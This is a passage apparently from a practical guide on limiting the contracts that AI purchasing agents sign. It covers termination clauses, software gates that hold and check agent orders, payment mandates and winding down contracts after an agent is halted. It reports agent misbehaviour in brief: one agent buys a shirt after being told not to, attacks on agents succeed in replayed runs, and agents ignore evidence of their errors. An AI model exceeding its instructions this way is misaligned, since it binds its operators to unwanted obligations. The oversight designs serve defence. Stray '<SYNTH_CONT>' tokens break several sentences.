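Most US government contracts let the government terminate for convenience when its needs or priorities change, so it seldom has to wait for a break date. Contractors have no matching right. The Government Accountability Office's *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025) reports that agencies terminated nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal year 2024, though some of these may have ended because the contractor failed to perform. Some government leases are more restrictive, allowing the government to leave only after a fixed number of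 months.

The standard clause for fixed-price contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). An official sends a written notice stating how much of the work ends and when. The contractor must stop that work, place no further orders for it, end the related subcontracts and try to sell leftover materials as the official directs. The proceeds reduce what the government owes.

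If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the contractor receives:

- the contract price of finished goods that the government accepts;
- its costs on the unfinished work, including preparation;
- a fair profit on those costs;
- the reasonable cost of settling up, such as accounting, legal work and storage.

The supplier receives no profit on work it has not done. Suppose the packaging order had contained this clause, and the supplier had spent €6,000 on unusable cardboard when the notice arrived. It would recover the €6,000, perhaps €1,500 in profit at the contract's margin, and its settlement costs, compared with €30,000 in ordinary damages.

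Two rules stop a contractor from gaining more from termination than from performance. Apart from settlement costs, the payments cannot exceed the contract price. And if the contractor would have lost money on the whole job, it gets no profit and recovers only part of its costs. A supplier that had agreed to sell boxes for €0.50 when they cost €0.60 to make would recover about €5,000 of its €6,000 in costs.

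The government can also end part of a contract. With a similar right, the food company could cut its order from 10,000 boxes a month to the 1,000 it needs. The supplier could then ask for a higher price on the remaining boxes, since small runs often cost more per box.

For commercial products and services, the rule is shorter. The contractor receives the same percentage of the price as the percentage of work it completed before the notice, plus any charges it can show resulted from the termination. A private company can copy this rule more easily, but "charges" needs a definition or a limit.

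These exits still cost money. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* examined 438 contracts that the Department of Homeland Security ended, wholly or partly, between January and September 2025. The department had committed $1.67 billion to them. It later released $249 million but committed another $157 million to settlements and continuing work, according to ExecutiveGov. The net release was about $92 million, under 6% of the original sum, though much of the rest had probably paid for work already done. The department had publicly estimated that it might avoid $10.5 billion in costs, based on the most it could have spent under the contracts.

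FedScoop reports that the department spent $1.7 billion through other contracts to meet requirements affected by the terminations. An operator should subtract the price of a replacement when it estimates how much it would save by leaving a contract.

Settling a terminated contract also takes time. Federal contractors generally have a year to submit their claims. Regulators proposed in 2026 to cut this to 90 days, but contractors without final figures may then add protective estimates, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). A private operator that gives a supplier two weeks to list its costs may get an inflated list for the same reason.

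Courts have generally upheld the government's right to end contracts for its own convenience, and a contractor that alleges bad faith needs clear and convincing evidence. A private company should expect less deference. If it can drop a contract at any time without notice or payment, an American court may find that it never promised anything and that there is no contract to enforce. A notice period or a cancellation payment usually avoids this problem.

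### Caps on damages and transfers to someone else

A cap on damages limits the cost of breaking the contract, but it does not give the operator a right to leave. If the packaging order capped the buyer's liability at 5% of the price, refusing the boxes would cost the buyer €6,000 instead of €24,000, and the supplier would bear the other €18,000.

An exit clause has to cover claims for the price as well as claims for damages. In *White & Carter v McGregor* (1961), the sales manager of a Scottish garage signed a three-year contract for advertisements on litter bins, and the garage tried to cancel the same day. The advertising company refused, displayed the advertisements for three years and claimed the full price. The House of Lords allowed the claim by three to two. Later courts have limited the rule. A supplier of boxes could rarely use it because the buyer has to take delivery, but a seller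 of advertising or software may not need the buyer's cooperation.

A right to assign or sublet lets the operator pass the contract to someone who wants it. Assignment transfers the operator's position to a new party, while subletting makes the operator a landlord to its own tenant. The original landlord risks getting a weaker occupant, so it will usually want to approve the newcomer.

A subletting tenant still owes its own landlord the full rent. If the rent is €6,000 a month and the subtenant pays €4,500, the tenant must cover a shortfall of €36,000 over 24 months. Assigning the lease may not end the risk either, because English landlords often require the departing tenant to guarantee the new one. The rights to sublet and assign also lose value in a downturn, when many tenants want to leave and few want to move in.

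### What the counterparty gives up

Suppliers have good reason to dislike these exits. A supplier may need two years of orders to recover the cost of a new machine, and its bank may not lend against a contract that the customer can end next month. Customers who ask for an easy exit are also more likely to use it. And an operator that can cancel its agent's mistaken contracts for free has less reason to prevent the mistakes, although only the operator can test and supervise the agent.

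The supplier can respond by raising the price, asking for a deposit or refusing the deal. A deposit may be worse for the operator than a higher price, since the operator could lose the money if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier could also demand the same exit for itself, but that would defeat the purpose of a fixed-price electricity contract, because the supplier would leave as soon as market prices rose.

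If the supplier names a price for an exit right, the operator can compare that price with the likely saving. Suppose a landlord charges an extra €3,000 at signing for the right to end a lease early. Without that right, a tenant who left on the same date would still owe €20,000 in rent.

| Chance that the tenant will use the break | Expected saving | Gain or loss after the €3,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
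| 5% | €1,000 | −€2,000 |
| 10% | €2,000 | −€1,000 |
| 15% | €3,000 | €0 |
| 25% | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| 40% | €8,000 | €5,000 |

On average, the right is worth buying if the chance of using it is above 15%, which is the premium divided by the saving. If one attempt in five would fail because of a late notice or an unmet condition, the threshold rises to about 19%. For the shop lease, where the break saves €126,000, a €3,000 premium would break even at a 2.4% chance of use. Estimates of this chance should account for changes in the business as well as faults in the agent.

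If the landlord could not find a new tenant, it would lose the €20,000 that the tenant saves. With a 15% chance of a break, the landlord would want at least €3,000 and the tenant should pay at most €3,000, so neither gains much from the clause. If the landlord could relet the premises and lose only €8,000, it would need just €1,200 for a right worth €3,000 to the tenant, which leaves more room for a deal. A longer notice period helps because it gives the landlord time to find a new tenant.

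Like someone buying insurance, an operator may reasonably pay more than the average saving if a €20,000 loss would be hard to absorb. It has less reason to do so for dozens of small contracts, where it can afford an occasional loss.

### A specimen clause

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-1 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price) (Short Form)* (1984) is only two sentences long because it leaves compensation to the rest of the regulation. Private contracts have no equivalent regulation to rely on, so they have to state what the buyer will pay. The clause below is for a supply agreement between two businesses, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to the governing law.

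| Clause | Note |
|---|---|
| 1. An order above €1,000 from the Buyer's automated system takes effect only when [name] confirms it from [address]. If [name] does not reply within two working days, the order lapses. | The supplier learns the agent's limit and knows what silence means. The agent must have no access to the address. |
| 2. The Buyer may cancel all or part of an order at any time by written notice to [address]. A person must send the notice. No other condition applies. | A small unpaid sum cannot defeat the right, and a faulty agent cannot cancel good orders. |
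| 3. On receiving the notice, the Supplier shall stop work on the cancelled part, buy nothing more for it, and take reasonable steps to reuse or resell the materials. | This keeps the bill from growing after the notice. |
| 4. The Buyer shall pay the price of goods finished before the notice arrives. For the other cancelled goods, it shall pay the costs that the Supplier cannot avoid or recover, plus 5% of their price. This second payment may not exceed 25% of their price, and the Supplier has no further claim for them. | The 5% partly replaces lost profit. The limit lets the buyer enter a maximum exit cost in its register. A supplier that buys materials far ahead will want a higher limit. |
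| 5. The Buyer may pause, change or replace its automated system without charge. Orders already in effect continue until the parties perform them or the Buyer cancels them. | Correcting the agent is not a breach, and the supplier knows that a correction does not cancel its orders. |

Suppose the manager at the food company confirms the order for 10,000 boxes a month without noticing the extra digit. On 4 March the company cancels 9,000 boxes a month, or 216,000 over two years, priced at €108,000 in total. The supplier has finished none of these but has spent €6,000 on cardboard for them that it cannot reuse. Under the clause the company pays that €6,000 plus €5,400, a total of €11,400. Without the clause, the company would owe €27,600 if smaller runs cost the supplier no more per box.

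The supplier might ask for €0.51 a box instead of €0.50 in return. That would add €240 to the price of the 24,000 boxes the company needs. The extra €240 is worth paying if the chance of such an error is above about 1.5%.

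## Enforcing the limits in software

Written instructions do not reliably limit what an agent signs, as Liu's negotiation tests showed. An operator gets a firmer limit from a gate, a separate program between the agent and the outside world. The agent can propose an order, but only the gate has the passwords and payment details needed to place it.

### One order through the gate

The retailer's mandate, set out earlier, limits its agent to €1,000 per contract and €20,000 outstanding, and requires every obligation to end by 31 March. On 1 February the agent proposes to buy 600 candles for €840 (€1.40 each), with delivery on 15 February and payment by 15 March. The retailer can cancel for a 10% fee until the supplier ships the candles.

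| Step | What happens to the candle order | What the step can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent fills in a form with the supplier, goods, quantity, price and dates | Orders with missing or vague terms | A complete order for the wrong goods |
| Classification | The gate records that the retailer can cancel for €84 | An order with no exit going out unnoticed | Mistakes in the recorded cancellation terms |
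| Check against the mandate | The gate compares the order with the limits and the register | Orders that exceed a limit | Bad orders within the limits |
| Holding | The order waits until 5 p.m. | Orders still waiting when someone halts the agent | Faults that nobody notices by 5 p.m. |
| Approval | The order skips this step because it is within the limits | Unwise orders, if the manager reads them | Mistakes that look reasonable |
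| Dispatch | The gate sends exactly the terms it checked | Late changes and accidental repeats | The supplier's acceptance |
| Entry in the register | The gate records the order before sending it and adds the supplier's reply | Contracts that nobody can find later | The obligation itself |

If the shop needs only 60 candles, the order still passes every step. The agent may even have had access to the right figure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a language model classified the runs and few of the tasks resembled purchasing. They still suggest adding a check at the proposal stage that compares the quantity with recent sales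 and doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning.

The check against the mandate has to take other orders into account. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary authorisation software checks each request separately, so it can miss a series of actions that are each permitted but together do something nobody permitted.

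The gate should count an order towards the total as soon as it starts holding the order. Suppose the retailer already has €18,900 outstanding, which leaves room for either the candles or another agent's €500 order of wrapping paper, but not both. If the gate waits until dispatch to count them, both orders could pass the check and take the total to €20,240.

An agent may also pass work to a helper agent. Under Tallam's design, the helper has only those permissions that everyone in the chain holds and that have not expired. A helper with its own limit of €3,000 could still spend no more than €1,000 for this retailer. Tallam's program ran each check in a few microseconds, so the checks need not slow purchasing down. But nobody has yet tested the full design with live agents.

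### Classifying actions by reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The purchasing examples below are new.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a price list | Act |
| R1, restorable | The operator has a full record of the earlier state and can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a draft order | Act, then notify |
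| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | The candle order before shipping | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | An order that only the supplier's goodwill can cancel | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Telling a supplier the most the shop would pay | Never act without approval |

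An action's class depends on its details as well as on the tool used. An ordering tool can place an R2 order with one supplier and an R3 order with another, so the gate needs each supplier's cancellation terms. Waghmare and Sufi's program puts any action it does not recognise in R4, which is a sensible default.

They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Of these, 333 have no outside effect. They classified 115 of the other 203 as irreversible and only 18 as compensable. These labels are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were stricter. An operator with a dozen tools should classify them by hand.

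MCP's own labels let developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but not indicate that a user can cancel an action for a fee. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to the five classes, the result differed from their draft classification for 118 of 481 tools, including every compensable one.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a guard based on the classes would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. The guard flagged that action in all 29, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing flagged 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule.

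All 11 extra detections came from treating web page visits as possible leaks. A visit can leak data because an agent can put the data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted visits as ordinary reading, the guard also flagged only 18 attacks. Every run came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

For an operator, the total number of approval requests may matter more than the nine extra ones. Both rules triggered about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a request. However, the replay allowed no advance budget for compensable actions, which a mandate can provide. With such a budget, the candle order could go ahead without a manager because its €84 exit cost is known and small.

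### Compensating transactions

The idea of a compensating action comes from databases. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and the database locks the data involved until it finishes. If a transaction takes hours, other users have to wait. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, that each take effect immediately. Each step that may need undoing has a compensating transaction *C*. If the third step fails, the system runs

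*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

A retailer planning a market stall might reserve the pitch (*T*₁), order candles (*T*₂) and hire a van (*T*₃). If no van is available, it cancels the candles (*C*₂) and then the pitch (*C*₁). These cancellations do not restore the original situation, because the retailer has paid the €84 fee and the supplier may already have turned away another customer.

The order of the steps affects the cost. If the pitch is non-refundable, the retailer should reserve it last, once it has the van and the candles. Compensation can also fail, for example if the supplier shipped the candles an hour before the cancellation arrived. In a database, the organisation that runs *T*₂ usually also controls *C*₂. But a buyer can cancel an order only if the contract or the supplier allows it, and software cannot create a right to cancel that the contract lacks.

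SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies sagas to language-model agents. The model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order if a step fails. This reduces the programming needed, but a model that misreads a supplier's terms may plan a cancellation that the supplier will refuse.

An automatic undo can also destroy work that someone did in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file to its saved version always erased a colleague's later edit. Another procedure first checked for later changes and left the file alone if it found any. The gate needs a similar check before it cancels an order. A manager may have added 200 candles to the order for a customer, and cancelling the whole order would remove those too.

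Ding and colleagues found rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. They note that this figure combines three abilities: restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing effects in the outside world. The last is the rarest, and they found no work that tested whether a system could reverse outside effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

When an operator corrects an agent, it often halts the agent and withdraws its access. If the cancellation software uses the agent's login, it can then no longer send the cancellations. The operator should therefore give that software its own login, which keeps working after the agent's stops and cannot place new orders.

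### Looking for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) requires a search for a compensating action before an agent changes anything. For each type of work, a person writes a table of which actions undo which others. POLAR searches this table for a sequence that would reverse the planned change, and scores the sequence from 0 to 1.

An exact inverse scores *w*, the table author's confidence in the entry. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as before a deadline, scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation at a loss scores

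*w* × (1 − *l*),

where *l* is a weight that the author gives to the loss. Actions that use something up for good, or that have an effect outside the system, score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80.

With *w* = 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.10 for the cancellation fee, the candle order would score 0.855 and go ahead. With a loss weight of 0.20, it would score 0.76 and POLAR would block it. The calculation is easy to audit, but a wrong entry in the table gives a wrong score.

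Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents completed more tasks with POLAR than without it in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones got worse. On the shop tasks, one strong model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had blocked many returns and exchanges because of their outside effects, and customers may well have had good reason to ask for them.

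The airline gains may have come simply from blocking more actions. In a separate test with one model, the researchers left only exact inverses in the table. The airline table had none, so POLAR blocked almost every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 with the full table. None of the tests measured how much harm POLAR prevented.

A purchasing agent could hardly work under such a veto because almost every contract has an outside effect. The search is more useful for deciding who approves an order. If the gate finds a cheap and certain way to cancel, the agent can act within its budget. Otherwise, the order goes to a manager. POLAR includes a version that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted.

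### Holding actions back

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays an agent's outside actions until a program has checked the whole task. The agent's changes to files go into a separate copy, while messages and requests to other services wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. If the task passes the check, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages and requests; otherwise, it discards them all.

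This can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary in a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected five more afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. The average task took 31 seconds instead of 26 when a preset policy approved every risky action, and it would take longer if a real manager had to review them.

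The perfect score calls for some caution because the researchers built the 45 tasks around five types of risk that Cordon checks for, and bad purchases were not among them. Cordon would release an order for ten times too many boxes unless someone had given it a rule about quantities. It also cannot recall a message after release or control tools that bypass it.

Holding every message until the end of a task would make negotiation impossible, because the supplier cannot answer a question it has not received. The gate has to release a negotiating agent's messages one at a time, so it cannot check the whole conversation in advance, but it can still hold the final acceptance.

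A hold also helps when the operator halts an agent, because the gate can discard any orders still waiting. With two orders a day and a 24-hour hold, this stops about two orders. If the operator took ten days to notice the fault, the other 18 have already gone to the supplier. A cooling-off clause of the same length would let the operator cancel as many, but a hold does not need the supplier's consent. However, prices can change or stock can sell out while an order waits.

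### Sending an order once and recording it

If the connection drops while the gate is sending the candle order, the gate may have no record of whether the supplier received it. Sending it again could bring the total to 1,200 candles. Software engineers normally solve this with a reference number that lets the recipient recognise and ignore a repeat.

When a restored agent repeats an order, it writes the request afresh, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a reference number calculated from the wording may not match the old one. The gate should therefore assign the number and store it outside the agent's memory. It should also hold any new proposal that closely resembles a recent order until a person has compared the two. When it is unclear whether an action went out, Cordon does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed. For an €840 order, someone can telephone the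 supplier to check.

The gate should write the register entry before it sends the order. If it sent the order first and then crashed, the retailer could have a contract with no record of it. The entry starts as "sent, no reply", and the gate updates it when the supplier answers.

The agent's own report that it has placed an order is weak evidence. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate program that looks at the screen after the agent has finished and checks that the intended change took place and that protected information stayed the same. For the candle order, the program would check that the supplier's confirmation shows 600 candles for €840 and that nothing else, such as a monthly subscription, has appeared in the basket. Yang and colleagues found that their system followed the user's requirements better than ordinary agents did, but needed more computing.

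### Payment mandates

The supplier cannot see that the retailer's gate has checked an order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent carry signed proof of its authority, called a mandate, to the other companies in a purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, when the protocol's terms were intent, cart and payment mandates. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

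If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and sign both mandates for that exact purchase. An agent that shops alone needs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a specific basket. The candle purchase would work like this:

1. At 9 a.m. the manager signs open mandates for candles costing up to €1,000, valid until 5 p.m. They name the agent's digital key, so another agent cannot use them. The manager signs on a screen that no language model controls.
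2. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs its contents and price: 600 candles for €840.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this basket. They contain a digital fingerprint of the supplier's signed offer, so any later change to the offer would show.
4. The supplier checks the basket against the limits on goods, and the payment companies check the payment against the limits on spending. Both must use ordinary code for this, even if they use language models elsewhere.
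5. Each side returns a signed receipt.

With these limits, an order for 6,000 candles at €8,400 should fail. An order for 600 when the shop needs 60 would pass.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. Expiry ends the agent's power to buy but has no effect on what it has already bought. A mandate that lasts one afternoon could authorise a two-year subscription unless it also limits the length of the contract. AP2 lets its users define new kinds of limit, so an operator could add this one, but it would work only with merchants whose software can check it.

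An agent could also try to use one €1,000 mandate in several shops. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. That rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. The operator should therefore also have its gate or its payment provider enforce a limit on total spending.

Proof of authority does not release the operator from a purchase. AP2's records can show what each party saw, but the protocol leaves others to resolve disputes. If the purchase was within the limits, the manager's signature helps the supplier prove that the retailer is bound. The records help the retailer only if the purchase exceeded limits that the supplier had received.

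Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a dispute that accurate records would not settle. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one through an account that the user connected weeks earlier. The shop has a record of a valid login, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links these records. A US Senate bill from July 2026, S. 5051, would generally require such agents to keep records of their actions, but would not expressly require companies to link their records. Even with complete, linked records, the user would still need a rule or a promise that entitles them to a refund.

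### Card disputes

A cardholder can ask the bank to reverse a payment, but an agent's mistake doesn't fit the usual grounds well. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the identity-checking company Nametag, says that banks hold a customer responsible once the customer has authorised an AI to act. Painter has a commercial interest in the problem because Nametag sells a possible remedy.

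US law gives his view some support. It limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. The statute refers to a person, so whether it applies to software is open to argument. A cardholder who gave an agent the card to shop with would still struggle to call the purchase unauthorised. Other common grounds for disputing a charge are that the goods never arrived, were faulty or did not match their description. None of these applies to 600 candles that arrived in good condition and as described.

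Winning a card dispute may not end the contract either. The bank returns the money, but the supplier can still claim the price if the order was binding. Someone who successfully disputes one month's subscription charge may still owe payment for the remaining months.

American Express has promised broader protection. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company would cover mistaken purchases by registered agents. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the cardholder must have authorised the agent, and the agent must have sent the company a verified record of what the customer wanted. The page described the protection as a future service for eligible customers. By November, Kiplinger called American Express the only card provider to offer such protection. An operator should check whether its card and agent qualify before relying on the protection.

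### Contracts that execute themselves

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep, so no single company controls it. Some blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, that move money automatically when their conditions are met. Once the network has confirmed a payment, no bank or administrator can reverse it. The payer gets the money back only if the program contains a refund function or the recipient agrees to return it.

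Large losses have occasionally led to exceptions. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Most of the network's users adopted an altered record that returned the money, while a minority kept the original. But when an accident in 2017 froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, users did not agree on a rescue. A retailer could not expect users to change the record for a transaction as small as €840 of candles.

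Some permissions on a blockchain outlast the agent that gave them. On Ethereum, the owner of a digital token can allow a smart contract to withdraw either a limited or an unlimited amount. If an agent gives this permission on Friday and the operator halts the agent on Saturday, the contract can still withdraw tokens on Sunday. The operator can cancel the permission only by sending another transaction signed with the same digital key, which is impossible if the operator destroyed the only copy of the key as part of the correction.

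A court can still order a counterparty to repay money it had no right to keep, but the operator first has to find out who received it. Prevention therefore matters more for these payments than for card payments. The operator can build a spending cap into the wallet, require a second key that only a person holds, or add a delay during which someone can cancel. If a smart contract has no refund function, the gate should treat any payment to it as irreversible.

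### Messages that make contracts

A gate that checks only payments can miss a contract being formed, as almost happened with the onion contract. A supplier might write, "We can deliver 600 candles a month until December at €1.30. Shall we go ahead?" If the agent replies "Perfect, thanks", the retailer may be committed to buying candles every month until December, even though the agent never used a payment tool.

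Even an emoji can be enough to accept a contract. In *South West Terminal v Achter Land & Cattle* (2023), a grain buyer in Saskatchewan texted a farmer a photograph of a flax contract and asked him to confirm it. The farmer replied with a thumbs-up emoji and never delivered the flax. The court held that he had accepted the contract, partly because he had confirmed earlier ones with replies such as "ok" and "yup", and ordered his company to pay about C$82,000.

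Researchers disagree on how reversible a message is. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify messages to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The stricter view suits acceptances better, because an acceptance normally binds by the time it reaches the other side. A correction sent a minute later is only a request to be released from the contract. A question about opening hours carries no such risk, and an agent that had to hold every such message for approval would be of little use.

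Email and chat should therefore pass through the same gate as payments, but the gate must identify messages that might bind the operator. Searching for words such as "agree" or "confirm" would have missed the thumbs-up. The gate should also check the message the agent is answering, and hold any reply to an offer or a request for confirmation.

Even a good filter makes mistakes. Suppose an agent sends 200 messages a day, two of which accept offers, and the filter catches 95% of acceptances but also stops 5% of harmless messages. Someone has to read about 12 messages a day, ten of them harmless, and one acceptance still gets through about every ten days. The operator can limit the harm from missed acceptances by agreeing with its regular suppliers that a purchase is binding only if it has an order number from the gate. Saying so in every email helps with new suppliers, although a court could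 ignore the statement if the operator regularly honoured orders without a number.

An agent with its own web browser and a saved card can order from a website without going through the gate, so the operator should keep saved cards and logged-in accounts out of that browser. Phone calls are harder to control because the gate cannot hold back what the agent says while a manager reviews it. An agent that phones suppliers should say at the start of each call that it can discuss terms but cannot accept them. The gate can then send any order in writing.

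## Winding down live contracts after a correction

Even an operator with good limits, exit clauses and software checks will sometimes find that its agent has signed contracts the operator doesn't want. The operator then has to stop the agent, keep meeting its existing obligations, and decide what to do about each contract. Knight Capital had no written procedure for this, and its staff improvised while the losses grew.

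### The first day

A sensible order is:

1. Close the gate to new orders and acceptances, and discard any that it is still holding.
2. Withdraw every open offer, and check that each withdrawal has arrived.
3. Put a person in charge of the payments and deliveries that are due, then revoke the agent's logins and keys.
4. Tell every counterparty that the agent no longer has authority.
5. Copy the messages, logs and settings before anyone repairs the agent.
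6. List the contracts that are live.

The first step is to stop the agent from signing, before staff list its contracts to find out how bad the problem is. Otherwise, an agent that signs four contracts a day will sign four more during a one-day search. The second step is to withdraw open offers, which is normally free until the other side accepts them. Staff should do this before revoking the logins, because they could otherwise lock themselves out of the mailbox that holds the offers.

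The notice to counterparties ends the agent's lingering authority, which could otherwise bind the operator if a second copy of the agent is still running. It should go to everyone the agent has dealt with, including those who have not signed anything yet. It might read:

> From 10 a.m. on 1 March, our purchasing agent cannot make, change or accept contracts for us. This notice does not cancel or confirm any existing orders. Ana Ruiz will contact you about those. Please send her a list of your open orders and offers with us.

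The replies will reveal contracts that the register missed. The second sentence matters because confirming an order that the agent had no authority to make could ratify it. Declaring all the agent's contracts invalid is risky too. Many hedges use a standard form, the 2002 ISDA Master Agreement, and Mondaq's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement* lists a challenge to the validity of the agreement or of a confirmed trade among the form's events of default.

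Staff should copy the records before any repair because restoring the agent can erase evidence. An old message may prove that a supplier knew about a limit or noticed a mistake.

### Obligations that continue during the halt

Stopping the agent can put the operator in breach if the agent was also paying rent, shipping goods to customers or answering margin calls (demands for extra security when a hedge loses value). According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers, the 2002 ISDA form gives a party that misses a payment one business day after notice to pay, compared with three under the 1992 form. If the operator stops the agent on Friday morning and receives the bank's notice of a missed payment before business closes that day, the money has to arrive by Monday under the 2002 form, or the bank can end every trade under the agreement.

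The operator needs separate switches for making new commitments and performing existing ones. Ordinary scheduling software can make fixed payments without the agent. For everything else, a person needs a calendar of what falls due in the next two weeks, printed or stored outside the agent's systems.

That person should not pay everything automatically, since paying for an unauthorised order may ratify it. If the operator might want to dispute a contract, it should ask a lawyer whether it can pay while reserving its rights in writing.

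### Sorting the contracts

An operator whose agent has signed several hundred contracts can't study them all on the first day, but it can group them by their next deadline, their exit cost and the harm that performing them would do. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Trading activity wind-down* (2022), which tells large British banks how to prepare for closing their trading businesses, similarly suggests dividing the positions into groups, each with its own exit strategy.

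Staff usually start with the contract that has the nearest deadline, because a right to exit can expire while they work on something else. When two deadlines are close together, they start with the contract where more could be lost. Preventing serious harm takes priority over both considerations. For example, if an agent has ordered chemicals for a site that can't store them safely, staff should stop the delivery whatever it costs.

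The operator then has five choices for each group.

| Choice | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perform | The contract is useful, or costs less to keep than to leave | It renews before anyone reviews it |
| Renegotiate | The counterparty can reuse the goods or premises | The release leaves some claims open |
| Terminate under the terms | The contract has a break or cancellation clause | The notice is late or misses a condition |
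| Transfer or offset | Someone else wants the lease or the goods, or an opposite trade can cancel a hedge | The new party fails to pay and the operator still owes |
| Breach and pay | The counterparty's loss is small and easy to calculate | A lawsuit, or a default under a linked contract |

Honoring the live contracts is often the right choice. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to close the positions it can exit without undue cost and hold the rest until they expire, hedging the risk where possible. Zillow likewise kept buying the homes it had already contracted to buy, and it expected its wind-down to take several quarters (Zillow Group, 2021).

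### What the counterparty can claim

To compare breach with the other choices, the operator has to estimate the damages it would owe. In general, a counterparty cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. Lawyers call this the duty to mitigate, although a counterparty that ignores it cannot be sued for doing so and only recovers less in damages. The party in breach normally has to prove the size of the reduction.

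An English landlord can avoid the duty to mitigate its losses by leaving the lease in force and claiming the rent. In *Reichman & Anor v Beveridge & Anor* (2006), two solicitors closed their practice with nearly two years left on a five-year office lease at £23,010 a year. They complained that the landlords had not marketed the office, had turned down a possible replacement tenant and had refused to discuss a payment for ending the lease. The Court of Appeal held that none of this would be a defence, because the duty to mitigate applies to claims for damages and rent is a debt.

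A court can refuse such a claim if keeping the contract in force is "wholly unreasonable" and damages would be an adequate remedy. The judges thought that a tenant would very rarely meet this test. As they understood English law, a landlord who took back the office and relet it for less could not recover the difference, so damages would not be adequate. They also thought it was not unreasonable to leave the tenants to find their own replacement. Pawlowski (2018), in *Landlord's duty to mitigate*, asks whether courts should revisit the decision and cites earlier cases that the judges did not consider. Until a court does so, a tenant in England should assume that it will owe the full rent.

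Under section 1951.2 of the California Code (2023), a landlord can't recover damages for lost rent if the tenant proves the landlord could reasonably have avoided the loss. However, the law firm Schorr Law explains that a lease can let the landlord keep it in force and collect rent as it falls due, provided the tenant may sublet or assign. A Californian tenant with such a clause is in much the same position as an English tenant.

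If the buyer refuses goods that have a ready market, the seller can usually claim the contract price minus the market price. A buyer who refuses €1,000 of flour that now sells for €850 owes €150. That measure is too low for a seller with enough spare capacity to have supplied both the original buyer and the next one, who may be able to claim its lost profit instead. For custom-made goods that nobody else wants, the seller's claim is the contract price minus whatever it saves by stopping.

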